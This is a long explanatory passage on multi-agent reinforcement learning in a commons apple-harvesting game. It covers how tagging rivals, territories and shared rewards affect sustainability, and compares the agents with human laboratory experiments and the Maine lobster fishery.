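Random agents also skew the baseline because they fire often and sometimes hit one another by accident. This may be why peace was lower at the very start than later in the naivety phase. The orchard's early health could therefore be partly due to these hits leaving fewer active agents, as well as to inefficient picking.

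### Why better harvesting reduced the harvest

Rewards in the commons game fell because the agents were learning to harvest well. In most single-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, a long fall in reward suggests that something has gone wrong with the learning.

The five-square patch shows why. Suppose it has three apples left and several agents share whatever grows above that number. If one of them takes an extra apple, the patch needs about 33 steps to return to three. With a discount factor of 0.99, the harvest the group loses in the meantime is worth about 2.5 apples now. A lone agent would bear the whole loss, so it should leave the apple. With two agents, each loses about 1.25 apples, still more than the one apple it could take. With three, each loses only about 0.8, so an agent gains by taking the apple.

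This calculation leaves out the time agents spend walking and assumes that the others let the patch recover. If they don't, an agent has even less reason to hold back, because another will soon take the apple. An unskilled agent often misses apples it would benefit from taking, which protects the patch for everyone. As it improves, it misses fewer and collects more than it would have if it had stayed unskilled. When all twelve agents improve, the patches disappear and every agent can end up with less.

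No single agent could have reversed this by going back to its old behaviour. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, point out that any solution has to change what a critical fraction of the users do. They also use the term "autocurriculum" for the series of new problems that learners can keep creating for one another. When one learner changes its strategy, the best response for the others changes too, and their responses change the problem again.

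Across the three phases, what was worth learning changed as the other agents improved. While the others were still clumsy, an agent gained most by learning to find apples quickly. Once all the agents had learned this, apples became scarce and speed was no longer enough. Tagging, which had been a waste of time, became worth learning. Agents in the tragedy phase were better at harvesting than they had been at the start, but they had far fewer apples to harvest.

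For this reason, Perolat and colleagues warn that individual rewards are not enough to track how a group of learners is doing. The total harvest could be the same midway through the decline and at some point in the recovery, although the agents were behaving quite differently. Peace was high during the decline and falling during the recovery, so measuring it helps distinguish the two.

### The run without the beam

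Efficiency rose as tagging spread, but tagging may not have been the cause, because the agents might also have been learning to leave more apples on the trees. Perolat and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the same open map with the beam disabled. Sustainability ended up considerably lower than with the beam, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the agents needed the beam to recover. It also suggests that they learned little restraint by themselves, although a lone agent had learned it on the small map. Without the beam, an agent could not stop others from taking whatever it left.

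Later papers differ on whether agents in the mature phase restrained their harvesting. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, describe agents adopting more sustainable strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attribute the sustainability to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. The run without the beam supports Wu and Silva's reading, as does the original explanation that agents still in play could harvest more freely. But none of the four measures records how many apples an agent passes up, so they cannot rule out some restraint alongside the tagging.

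It is also unclear whether almost every group of agents recovers or only some do. The same NIPS reviewer asked how many training runs the main results were averaged over and what the shading around the curves represented, but the published caption gives neither. Caftory and colleagues have since reproduced the fall and recovery with the same type of learner, but they show only a single run, and agents they trained with a different algorithm never escaped the tragedy.

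## How did removing rivals work as population control?

Each agent in the orchard tagged rivals to get more apples for itself, and none earned anything for keeping down the number of harvesters. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to this tagging. When apples are scarce, an agent benefits from a rival's absence, so agents learn to tag. Tagging leaves fewer agents harvesting at once, which gives the apples time to grow back.

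### Why scarcity makes tagging pay

Whether tagging a rival is worth the time it takes depends on how scarce the apples are.

Suppose two agents share a patch that grows one apple every 10 steps, and they pick each apple as soon as it appears. Each gets an apple every 20 steps on average. If one spends three steps tagging the other, it gives up about 0.15 apples. It then has the patch to itself for 25 steps and collects 2.5 apples instead of 1.25. In a full orchard, the same agent might pick an apple every two steps whether or not the other is there. If it spent three steps tagging the other agent there, it would lose 1.5 apples and gain none, because it was already picking as fast as it could.

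Leibo and colleagues saw this pattern in Gathering, the two-player game the beam came from. When apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, agents did not learn to tag, however much they valued future rewards. When apples were scarcer, agents that valued future rewards more (those with a higher discount factor) tagged more, probably because tagging brings extra apples only later, once the rival has gone. In the lake and the fish war, by contrast, valuing the future more is a reason to take less.

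Skill also affected how often agents tagged each other. Agents with larger neural networks tagged more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a rival, a skill that takes more learning than picking apples. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience tagged less, apparently because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

Tagging a rival in Gathering only shifted apples from one agent to the other, since every apple came back after a fixed time. In the commons game, tagging a rival also leaves more apples in place to seed new ones. The agent that fires only has to learn that firing tends to bring it more apples, and doesn't need to foresee the regrowth. The regrowth may also benefit the ten agents that neither fired nor were hit.

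### Peace as a head count

The peace measure, the average number of agents in play, is the effective population size under another name. If N agents land k hits in an episode of T steps, and each hit removes a rival for d steps, then

P = N − kd/T

For example, if each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, 160 hits take away 4,000 of the 12,000 agent-steps that twelve agents have in a 1,000-step episode, leaving an average of 8 agents in play. The same agents return after each removal, so the total stays at twelve, unlike in simulations where animals are born and die.

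The agents don't have to fire very accurately or very often to achieve this. In the example, each agent in play lands a hit once every 50 steps. More generally, if each lands a hit with probability q per step, the number in play settles where departures match returns:

P = N / (1 + dq)

With d = 25 and q = 1/50, this again gives 12/1.5 = 8. Reducing this to 6 would require a hit every 25 steps. The formula also shows why tagging does not remove every agent, because fewer remain to fire as more leave play.

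Peace slightly overstates how many agents are harvesting because it also counts agents that are chasing rivals instead of picking apples. If each of the 160 hits took five steps of turning and aiming, the group would lose 800 agent-steps of harvesting, equivalent to having almost one more agent out of play.

Perolat and colleagues conclude that tagging brought the effective population below the orchard's carrying capacity, though they do not estimate that capacity. It depends on how fast each agent picks. Suppose a healthy orchard grows one apple per step. It could support 20 untrained agents that each pick an apple every 20 steps, but only 8 trained ones that each pick an apple every 8 steps. Twelve agents would then be within the carrying capacity before training and well over it afterwards. As the agents learned to harvest, the orchard could support fewer of them, but they also learned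 to tag, which reduced the number in play.

### What the Schelling diagrams show

Tagging might benefit each agent without benefiting the group. Perolat and colleagues compared individual and group payoffs using Schelling diagrams, which have one payoff curve for each option and a third for the group's average. The economist Schelling (1973) drew such diagrams in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* for choices like whether to wear a helmet in ice hockey.

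In the orchard, the options are a policy that uses the beam and a policy that does not. Perolat and colleagues simulated groups of twelve with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers, and estimated the average return of each type. In a group with r non-taggers, where each tagger collects A apples and each non-tagger B, the group's average is

[(12 − r)A + rB] / 12

To see which option is better for a single agent, one compares what it would collect as a tagger and as a non-tagger while the other eleven agents' choices stay fixed.

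After 500 episodes of training, while apples were still plentiful, switching one agent from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others, taggers and non-taggers alike. Tagging therefore already benefited the group, yet the agents in the main experiment were giving it up during this phase. A likely reason is that firing takes up only the shooter's time, while most of the benefit goes to the others. An agent that limits its own harvest in a commons faces the same problem.

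After 3,000 episodes, a tagger did better than a non-tagger however many of the others tagged. Tagging had therefore become the dominant choice, and the only Nash equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, though one NIPS reviewer thought the curve looked higher with six of each. The agents' self-interest therefore produced population control as a by-product, but also more tagging than was best for the group.

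In the later diagram, once more than five agents are non-taggers, each additional one raises the taggers' returns and lowers those of the other non-taggers. Schelling described a case with opposing slopes like these and called it "the commons". In his example, herders choose between two pastures, and a herder who switches leaves more grass for the herds at the old pasture and less for those at the new one. In the orchard, an additional non-tagger competes with the other non-taggers for apples, while the taggers have one fewer opponent firing at them and can still drive that agent away.

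Agents might not reach the better mix by themselves, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each agent collects 60 apples when all twelve tag. If seven stop tagging, the five taggers collect 110 each and the non-taggers 50 each, which raises the average to 75. But each non-tagger now collects less than it did when everyone tagged, and it might collect 100 if it alone started tagging again. As one agent after another switches, the average falls back to 60.

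Schelling suggested that people in such cases could share the gains by taking turns in the worse role, drawing lots for it, or having those who gain compensate those who lose. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a collection of games for testing groups of learning agents, mentions taking turns to harvest as a possible solution for a similar orchard. Taking turns could yield as many apples as excluding rivals, with less inequality, but it would require considerable trust, and the developers had never seen agents learn it spontaneously.

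The best mix in the diagram is seven non-taggers and five taggers, but this doesn't give the best effective population size, because non-taggers can be out of play and taggers can be picking apples. Not tagging also differs from restraint. In the 2017 orchard, a group made up entirely of non-taggers did worse than a mixed one, because agents that don't tag can still overharvest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) diagrams a seven-agent orchard in which some agents typically picked the last apple in a patch and others held back more. There, every additional restrained agent raised the group's total.

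### Was thinning enough?

Agents did much worse at preserving apples in the run without the beam, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer harvesters. The beam also deters agents from approaching apples near a rival, who might hit them, and it lets agents defend a territory. An agent that can keep others out of a patch has reason to harvest it slowly, because it will collect most of what grows back.

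An experiment could separate these effects by disabling the beam and removing agents at random, at the same rate as the trained agents removed one another. The effective population would be the same, but no agent could deter a rival or guard a patch. The agents would need to train under these conditions from the start, since policies that had learned to rely on the beam might fail without it for other reasons. If the orchard still recovered just as well, thinning would be enough to explain the result. If it recovered only partly, the difference would show how much the choice of targets had mattered.

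Training a smaller group would be simpler, but it would change the agents' incentives as well as the number harvesting. In a permanent group of eight, each agent bears about an eighth of the loss from harvesting an extra apple. If agents in a group of twelve are temporarily removed at random, so that eight are in play on average, each bears about a twelfth. This share can determine whether an agent gains from restraint, as it did in the fish war with different numbers of users.

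Willis and colleagues came close to running the small-group test when they trained agents in a similar orchard, starting with one and adding more until there were seven. The lone agent collected more apples than any larger group collected in total. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven stripped it. Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to each agent bearing a smaller share of the damage as the group grew, so these results cannot show the effect of thinning alone.

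The comparison under a common reward gives better evidence. All seven agents shared the total equally, so none had a reason to overharvest at the others' expense. Yet all would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood idle in an empty corner. Willis and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to coordinate several independent learners. Having fewer harvesters can therefore help even when the agents' interests fully coincide, though here it would have helped by avoiding poor coordination as well as by reducing demand.

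Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt Perolat and colleagues' 2017 game for ten agents and trained them with and without tagging. Tagging raised the total reward but lowered sustainability, whereas Perolat and colleagues had found that it raised sustainability. Dougherty and colleagues report one trial of each version in their own implementation, so chance or details of the set-up could explain the disagreement. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that tagging always preserves the stock, even when it raises the total reward.

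### How far was the tragedy "solved"?

Perolat and colleagues put the word "solved" in quotation marks, and how well it fits depends on the comparison. The recovery more than doubled the harvest from its lowest point during the tragedy, but left it only slightly above what untrained agents collected by moving at random. Random movement was never a stable alternative, since each agent had reason to learn to look for apples. But the comparison shows how much of the benefit of skill the group lost to overharvesting and conflict.

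The late Schelling diagram shows that a mixture of taggers and non-taggers would have produced a higher average return than universal tagging. Agents that combined skill with restraint might have done better still, but the diagram does not include them. Perolat and colleagues give no maximum possible harvest for the open map, so we can't tell how close the group came to it.

The total also doesn't show which agents lose out during the recovery, because the others can pick the apples that a removed agent misses. In the example with 160 hits, the agents spend a third of their time out of play on average. If the hits fall evenly, each of the twelve is out for about 333 steps. If they all fall on the same four agents, those four could miss the whole episode. Peace would be 8 in both cases, but equality would be about 0.67 instead of 1 if the four collected nothing and the other eight collected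 equal amounts.

Dougherty and colleagues object to treating this as a satisfactory solution because they think reducing the effective population through violence has alarming implications for real commons problems. They acknowledge that Perolat and colleagues set out to describe what agents would do, not to recommend it. The objection is about whether people should want such an outcome, which can't be determined from the number of apples.

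### What the designers supplied and what the agents learned

Perolat and colleagues supplied the beam, the length of a removal, the regrowth rule and the map. The agents had to learn how to aim, when to remove a rival and how often to fire. Since all rivals looked the same, the agents could choose targets only by cues such as position. A NIPS reviewer suggested letting agents see which rivals were taggers, to test whether they would form temporary alliances or avoid one another.

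Perolat and colleagues distinguish their experiment from models with hand-coded strategies because the recovery "was not assumed". Their agents had a beam that could remove rivals but no rule for using it. The course of training supports this distinction, since the agents gave up the beam at first and returned to it only after they had made apples scarce.

A beam that removes rivals didn't guarantee a recovery either. Wu and Silva trained ten agents with the same general learning method and a similar beam for 10,000 episodes. Without the reputation system they added in other runs, the average return per agent peaked at about 67 apples, then fell to about 50 and didn't recover.

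Still, the beam gave the agents much of the solution. They did not have to invent a way to remove a competitor temporarily and harmlessly, because tagging already did that, and the regrowth rule ensured that a pause in harvesting could help the stock. The agents had no comparable action for making an agreement, paying a rival to stay away or building a fence. Of the few ways they could reduce pressure on the orchard, only tagging forced others to stop harvesting.

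The designers' choice of removal time also set how strongly tagging could control the population. If each agent in play still lands a hit every 50 steps, the earlier formula gives an average of about 11 agents in play when removals last 5 steps, and 4 when they last 100. Learning could widen this gap, since the agents in Gathering used the beam more when removals lasted longer. A designer could therefore make tagging too weak to save the orchard, or so strong that most of the agents were out of play, without changing the learners or the reward for apples.

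## When do learners and people divide a commons into territories?

Tagging can reduce the number of harvesters in an orchard, and it can also let an agent keep a patch largely to itself. The agent then has the same reason as an owner to harvest slowly.

An owner can gain from restraint even without complete control of a patch. In the five-square patch described earlier, taking one apple too many reduces later harvests by about 2.5 apples. An agent that expects to collect a share s of those harvests loses 2.5s apples, so it gains by leaving the apple whenever s is more than 0.4. An owner who loses a third of the crop to intruders should therefore still leave the apple, provided the intruders don't strip the patch.

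### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues wanted to know whether learners would discover exclusion, or keeping other agents out of part of the resource. They found they had to give one agent an advantage, so they trained groups of twelve agents on the open map and let only one agent in each group fire the beam.

That agent learned to hold a territory. In one recorded episode, it kept the others out of a region in the lower left corner of the map. Across repeated training runs, the taggers moved over a smaller area than the other agents and collected more apples. The taggers generally kept their own areas well stocked, while the other eleven agents stripped the rest of the orchard.

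Having fewer agents in play can't explain much of this. If a lone tagger hits another agent every 50 steps, it makes 20 hits in an episode, which lowers the average number of agents in play only from 12 to 11.5. These hits change the pressure on one corner of the orchard much more than the total pressure.

The difference in range could be partly a result of the depletion, which makes the tagger's small range weaker evidence of a territory. An agent in the only corner with apples has no reason to leave, and agents in a stripped area have to wander to find any.

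### Walls, entrances and unequal land

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the ability to tag and varied the map instead, using four versions of the same four-region layout. To see whether an early advantage lasted, they picked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its rewards through the rest of training.

| Map | Inequality between agents | Early leader's advantage |
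|---|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | High | Temporary |
| The same, with apples closer together in one region | High | Lasting |
| Walled regions with two more entrances each | Low | None |
| The same apples with no inner walls | Low | None |

An agent can defend a region with one entrance by guarding that entrance. If the region has three entrances, rivals can come in behind the agent, so being the first to learn to defend it is no longer an advantage.

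The layout of the apples probably explains why the early leader kept its advantage on only one map. When all four regions were equally productive, an agent that learned later to defend a region could take over another one just as good. On the unequal map, where the other agents never caught up, apples grew back faster in the single dense region.

Even where the early leader lost its advantage, the harvest could remain very unequal. If each of the four regions has one owner, and the owners collect all the apples in equal amounts, the other eight agents get nothing. The equality score is then 4/12, or 0.33, whichever four agents are the owners.

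The comparison of maps shows how the agents divided the apples, but not how long the apples lasted. The evidence that excluding others preserved the apples comes mainly from the run with one tagger. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) also describes agents in walled regions that learned to repel invaders and then to harvest sustainably.

### People with plots of their own

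In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) tested how ownership affects human harvesters. They put 165 students in groups of five, and each group collected one-cent tokens on a shared grid of 20 by 50 squares. The tokens grew back by much the same rule as the orchard's apples.

In the first round, the players had no property and could not talk. Every group emptied the grid, on average 82 seconds into the four-and-a-half-minute round. Players collected about 180 tokens each, a third of the roughly 540 they could have collected by harvesting steadily. The groups with the most unequal shares tended to collect the most in total, because they included slow-moving players who gave the tokens time to grow back. Unskilled agents had protected the 2017 orchard in much the same way.

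Before the second round, the researchers imposed private property on nine groups, assigning each player a fifth of the grid. Another twenty groups could adopt the rule if at least three of the five players paid 50 tokens each, and nine of them did. Players could still take tokens from a neighbour's plot, at a 10 per cent risk of a fine for each one. The second round lasted 330 seconds:

| Groups | Tokens per player | Time until the last token |
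|---|---|---|
| Chose property | 278 | 290 seconds |
| Had property imposed | 289 | 319 seconds |
| Could have chosen property but did not | 178 | 86 seconds |

Property helped about equally whether or not the players had chosen it. But most players still didn't manage their plots well enough to collect the roughly 660 tokens that a well-kept plot could have yielded. Players stole about 16 tokens each on average, mostly from just across a border. They stole more when their neighbours' plots were fuller than their own, and did not tend to target those who had stolen from them.

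In the third round, the whole grid was open to everyone again. The groups that had chosen property collected 1,002 tokens in total, fewer than the 1,390 they collected with property but more than the 892 in their first round. Players who had voted for property kept harvesting cautiously, and those who had voted against it took advantage of their caution and collected more. Groups that had never had property did no better after emptying the grid twice, which Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues describe as "a surprising lack of spontaneous learning".

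### What talking and fines did

In that experiment, the researchers drew the boundaries. Perolat and colleagues note that territories have also "emerged spontaneously" in the laboratory, citing Janssen and Ostrom's *TURFS in the lab* (2008). Nobody imposed those territories, because the resource was open to everyone in all three rounds, but the players who divided it had first talked face to face. Without communication, players depleted the resource quickly in round after round.

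The players who talked agreed informally to divide the space and to slow their harvesting in various ways. Those who had already taken part in an experiment with private property made effective rules sooner, but mostly copied the property system from that experiment. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well and came up with a wider variety of rules.

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) compared the effects of talking and fines. Thirty-three groups of five played six four-minute periods on a 29-by-29 grid that started with 210 tokens. A group could collect about 665 tokens in a period by keeping half the grid full and then harvesting everything just before the end. For three consecutive periods, some groups could send text messages beforehand, some could fine one another during play, and some could do both. In the other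 three periods, groups could do neither. A player who imposed a fine lost one token, and the target lost two.

Groups that started without messages or fines emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third periods. Messages raised the harvest by about 92 tokens a period, from a baseline of roughly 300. Many groups agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time so the tokens could multiply. Groups that could send messages in the first three periods continued to harvest more after they lost that ability.

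Fines without messages did not increase the harvest. Players seldom used them, and many said afterwards that they feared retaliation. Players who were fined behaved no differently from the others. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that a fined player couldn't tell whether the fine was for harvesting too much, too fast or in the wrong place. When players could exchange messages before the period, those who were fined slowed down. But groups that used both fines and messages did worse once both were removed, while groups that had used only messages did not do worse after losing them.

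An agent hit by the time-out beam in the orchard stops harvesting even if it learns nothing from being hit, while a fined player can keep harvesting at the same speed. This may be why tagging helped the agents and fines alone did not help people, although the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

### Lobster territories in Maine

Perolat and colleagues also point to fisheries, where fishers have often divided the water among themselves. The best-known case is the Maine lobster fishery in the United States. According to *Capturing the Commons*, a study of changes in its territorial system, a newcomer needs a state licence and must be accepted by the "gang" of fishers from a particular harbour. Members may then fish only in that gang's waters. If outsiders repeatedly cross the boundary, someone secretly destroys their gear.

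In *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, Acheson and Gardner (2005) used game theory to explain how these territories changed over a century. In their model, groups decide whether to defend their own territory and whether to invade that of other groups. Better boats, transport costs, changes in the lobster population, law enforcement and a group's ability to organise all affect these decisions. Each of the three stages they identify in the fishery's history corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the model.

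Like the lone tagger, the lobster fishers use force to defend boundaries, and they need not be aiming to protect the stock. *Capturing the Commons* describes boundary changes as a by-product of conflicts over access to lobsters, with conservation "a secondary concern". Each lobster territory, though, belongs to a whole gang. Keeping outsiders away reduces the number of users, but the gang's members still share a commons. By the earlier calculation, even three equal owners would be too many for self-interest to protect the five-square patch.

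Territories alone were not enough to sustain the lobster catch. Harbour gangs had established theirs in the nineteenth century, yet the catch fell to 5.5 million pounds in 1933, from a more typical 15 to 22 million. Acheson and Gardner (2014) report in *Fishing failure and success in the Gulf of Maine* that it has exceeded 50 million pounds a year since 2000. They partly credit a conservation ethic that developed among the fishers and led them to support stricter laws, but say that nobody knows for certain what caused the collapse or the boom. Water temperature affects how many young lobsters survive, and the large fish that eat small lobsters had become scarce by the boom years.

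### Learners and people on the same task

The human experiments above resemble the 2017 orchard game, but the people and the agents never faced the same task. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people and agents directly in a different game, Clean Up. Five players collect apples from an orchard whose growth depends on a nearby river. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of the apples, eventually stopping it. Any player can clean the river, but can't pick apples while doing so. The problem is therefore who will maintain the resource, whereas in the 2017 game it was who would limit their harvest.

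The experiment used 120 people and two populations of 120 learning agents. In one condition, players had different colours and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the other, they all looked alike to one another. Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they could identify one another.

These agents were not purely selfish, however. The researchers added a second reward for reputation to the reward for apples:

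r = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the amount the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. With typical values of α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent that cleans two units less than average loses 5.4 points, and one that cleans two units more loses 0.36. The penalty for cleaning below the average is therefore 15 times the penalty for cleaning the same amount above it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same comparison, notes that most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Clean Up at all.

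Both people and agents relied on taking turns to clean the river, though they could have divided it into territories. Groups that took turns more consistently collected more apples. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to discover. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer, which clearly signals to the others that someone else should go. Five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate sections long enough to learn that this would work.

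The lone tagger in 2017 also began by moving at random, yet it did learn to hold a territory. The difference may be that an agent that defends a patch of apples gets the harvest from that patch, whereas an agent that looks after a section of river makes apples grow for everyone. It would gain nothing by keeping others away from that section.

### Is trial and error enough?

People who manage a commons bargain with each other, try to build consensus and appeal to officials. The 2017 agents could do none of this but sometimes preserved the orchard anyway, so Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough without advanced cognitive abilities. They add that nonhuman organisms also solve such problems.

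The laboratory experiments support part of this argument. Owning a plot made people harvest more slowly, as it did the lone tagger, even when the researchers had imposed the ownership rule. Both people and agents depleted the resource when they couldn't keep others out. Players who returned for a second experiment emptied the grid just as they had before, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the human failures.

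In the experiments, no human group reached a solution by trial and error alone. The groups learned little from repeated failure, and they improved when they could talk or when someone gave them property. This is evidence against the idea that trial and error works quickly, but it is weaker evidence about slow learning. The human groups played only three to six rounds, while the 2017 agents had learned almost nothing after six episodes and needed about 1,500 before their harvest began to recover.

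The people who couldn't talk also couldn't force a rival to stop harvesting. A fairer test would let human players use a time-out beam but not chat, and would run for many more rounds. If they started guarding patches, trial and error would look like a plausible explanation for some human territories.

Evidence from other animals is mixed. Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026), in *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, let 15 chimpanzees use sticks to eat from a shared pool of yoghurt. Each animal had one stick, and the yoghurt became unavailable once the group had removed all the sticks. Groups of four kept it available for longer than pairs did, and did best when the dominant chimpanzee got the least, whereas in the orchard the agent with the power to exclude others took the most. More tolerant groups of four were also more successful,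 so the chimpanzees' relationships, which the agents lacked, seem to have mattered.

Territories can form without anyone defending them. The review *Mechanisms of collective learning* describes simulated foragers that remember where they have found food and learn only from their own success. They ignore one another when they meet, but gradually settle into separate home ranges because visiting a patch that another forager has emptied brings no reward. On a map, these ranges could look much like areas that agents defend with a beam or that people agree to divide. Disabling the beam after training is one way to test whether defence keeps agents apart. If it does, other agents should move in and strip the owner's patch, but if they have learned to look for food elsewhere, they should stay away, at least at first.

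## Do selfish learners still avoid depletion in later tests?

Selfish learners mostly do not avoid depletion in later tests. Researchers have since rebuilt the apple commons with slower growth, different beams and newer learning algorithms. On open maps, agents that earn reward only for their own apples have usually depleted the apples and not recovered. They have done better on one type of map, where a single agent can guard the only entrance to a room full of apples.

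### Selfish agents on three maps

The main recent evidence comes from a suite of nine games built to run quickly on graphics processors. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained groups of seven agents on three orchard maps:

- Open: the only walls are around the edge.
- Closed: the apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each.
- Partnership: each room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to guard it.

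Agents can tag one another on all three maps. They learn independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely after it has turned out better than expected. Some groups have individual rewards and others share a common reward.

With individual rewards, the mean return was 67 on the open map, 71 on the closed map and 69 on the partnership map. With a common reward, it was 420, 338 and 342. Guo and colleagues describe returns on this scale as collective, which would make 67 about 10 apples per agent. The groups with individual rewards left between one and two apples on the map, while those with a common reward left 18 to 24.

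The selfish agents' returns hardly varied between training runs or maps, as we would expect if they picked the apples they started with and little else. The walls did not help them, although agents in the 2017 experiment had learned to defend rooms with one entrance. The groups with a common reward used the same learning method on the same maps, so the selfish agents failed because of their incentives, not because the method couldn't learn to harvest sustainably.

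### What one defector can do

The 2017 Schelling diagrams compared agents that tagged others with agents that didn't, while those in *SocialJax* compare agents that show restraint with agents that overharvest. Guo and colleagues took "cooperators" from groups trained on a common reward and "defectors" from groups trained on individual rewards. They mixed the two in different proportions and averaged the returns over 30 episodes.

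On all three maps, an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, but better by defecting if enough others defect. Guo and colleagues call this pattern fear, as opposed to greed, where an agent gains by defecting when many others cooperate. If these two policies were the only options, restraint would therefore be stable once everyone practised it. But a selfish learner could also behave almost like a cooperator and take slightly more from each patch. Training selfish agents from a cooperative starting point would show whether the restraint lasts.

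On the open map, a single defector severely reduces the other agents' returns by picking the last apple in one patch after another, and those patches never grow back. The cooperators have learned to leave plenty of apples in each patch, so they tend to harvest even less when a defector has thinned them.

On the closed map, a lone defector can't do this much damage, because after emptying one room it has to find the entrance to the other. The walls therefore give cooperators some protection even if nobody guards the entrances.

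### How much reward agents must share

Guo and colleagues also trained agents with rewards between the individual and common extremes. In their reward-exchange scheme, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The ratio in the table is how much another agent's apple is worth to an agent, relative to one of its own. The share kept follows from the formula with n = 7.

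| Ratio | Share of own reward kept | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual) | 100% | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (common) | 14% | 420 | 338 | 342 |

On the open map, giving away 60 per cent of each reward made almost no difference to the return, while giving away 75 per cent quadrupled it. The five-square patch from earlier suggests why. On these maps, an empty square's chance of regrowing an apple at each step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. A patch with three apples left grows a new one about every 20 steps, and a patch with two left about every 67. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking an apple when three are left reduces the present value of the group's future harvests by about 2 apples.

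An agent that takes the apple gains s. If all seven agents share the patch, each loses 2/7, or about 0.29, whatever the value of s, because the fractions that make up its reward add up to one. An agent does better by leaving the apple only if s is below 0.29, so taking it still benefits an agent that keeps 40 per cent of its reward but not one that keeps 25 per cent.

If only two agents use the patch, as might happen inside a room, an agent already benefits from restraint when each keeps 40 per cent. This fits the earlier improvement on the closed map. But the calculation covers one small patch and assumes that the other agents let it recover, so the close match with the open map may be partly luck.

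Guo and colleagues looked for the lowest ratio that gave at least 95 per cent of the best return. By this standard, the closed and partnership maps need a ratio of 0.75 and the open map needs a fully common reward. This difference is tentative, because a ratio of 0.75 on the open map gives 94 per cent of the best return, and the gap is smaller than the variation between runs with a common reward.

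Another scheme gives each agent a target for how its own reward should compare with the average of the others', expressed as an angle from 0° (all for itself) to 90° (all for the others). At 45°, an agent wants everyone to get the same amount, and an equal split meets this target whether the orchard is depleted or healthy. On the open map, groups with this target collected 68 apples, no more than ordinary selfish agents.

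At 90°, the groups collected about 255 apples and left 38 on the map, compared with 420 collected and 24 left under a common reward. Guo and colleagues explain that very altruistic agents may pass up apples so that others can have them. The number of apples left therefore shows whether a group preserved the orchard, but not whether it used the orchard well.

### Earlier tests in Melting Pot

The maps in *SocialJax* come mainly from Melting Pot, the DeepMind collection of games for groups of learning agents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, the developers tried three learning algorithms on each map, with both individual and common rewards. The open map had sixteen players. These are the average numbers of apples per agent, with ranges covering the three algorithms:

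| Map | Individual reward | Common reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16 | 51–66 | 30 |
| Closed | 51–99 | 17–28 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19–21 | 20–45 | 0.2 |

On the open map, trained selfish agents collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. The 2017 agents did similarly badly at the lowest point of their tragedy phase, but the open-map agents were still doing so at the end of training.

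On the closed map, by contrast, selfish agents did better than those with a common reward. A selfish agent that controls a room benefits from keeping intruders out and harvesting slowly. With a common reward, an agent earns the same whether it works or stands idle, and it can't easily tell which of its actions raised the total. The developers cite these two problems to explain why common rewards often led to worse results across the collection. On the partnership map, where guarding a room takes two agents, agents with a common reward collected at least slightly more than selfish ones under all three algorithms.

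Melting Pot also tests trained agents alongside unfamiliar agents. When two of the sixteen players on the open map were strangers that overharvested and often used the beam, the agents trained on a common reward collected 16–25 apples each, down from 51–66. With six such strangers they collected 5–13, fewer than the 16 or 17 that selfish agents collected alongside the same strangers. Like the defector in *SocialJax*, a few outsiders could undo most of the group's restraint. On the closed map, selfish agents lost little when they met strangers.

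*Melting Pot 2.0* repeated the comparison with retuned algorithms and seven players on the open map. Self-interested agents still failed to harvest sustainably there, and agents with a common reward did best on the open and partnership maps. In the test scenarios for the open map, five trained agents meet two strangers that overharvest. The best response is to harvest slowly and tag the strangers with the beam whenever they come too close to a patch.

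*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports progress on these scenarios with a method that steers agents towards actions that benefit one another. Its best agents kept more patches alive for longer than agents trained with ordinary PPO or with PPO on the group's summed rewards. This result is for the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how well the method usually works. It also depends on a change to the learning rule that the 2017 agents did not use.

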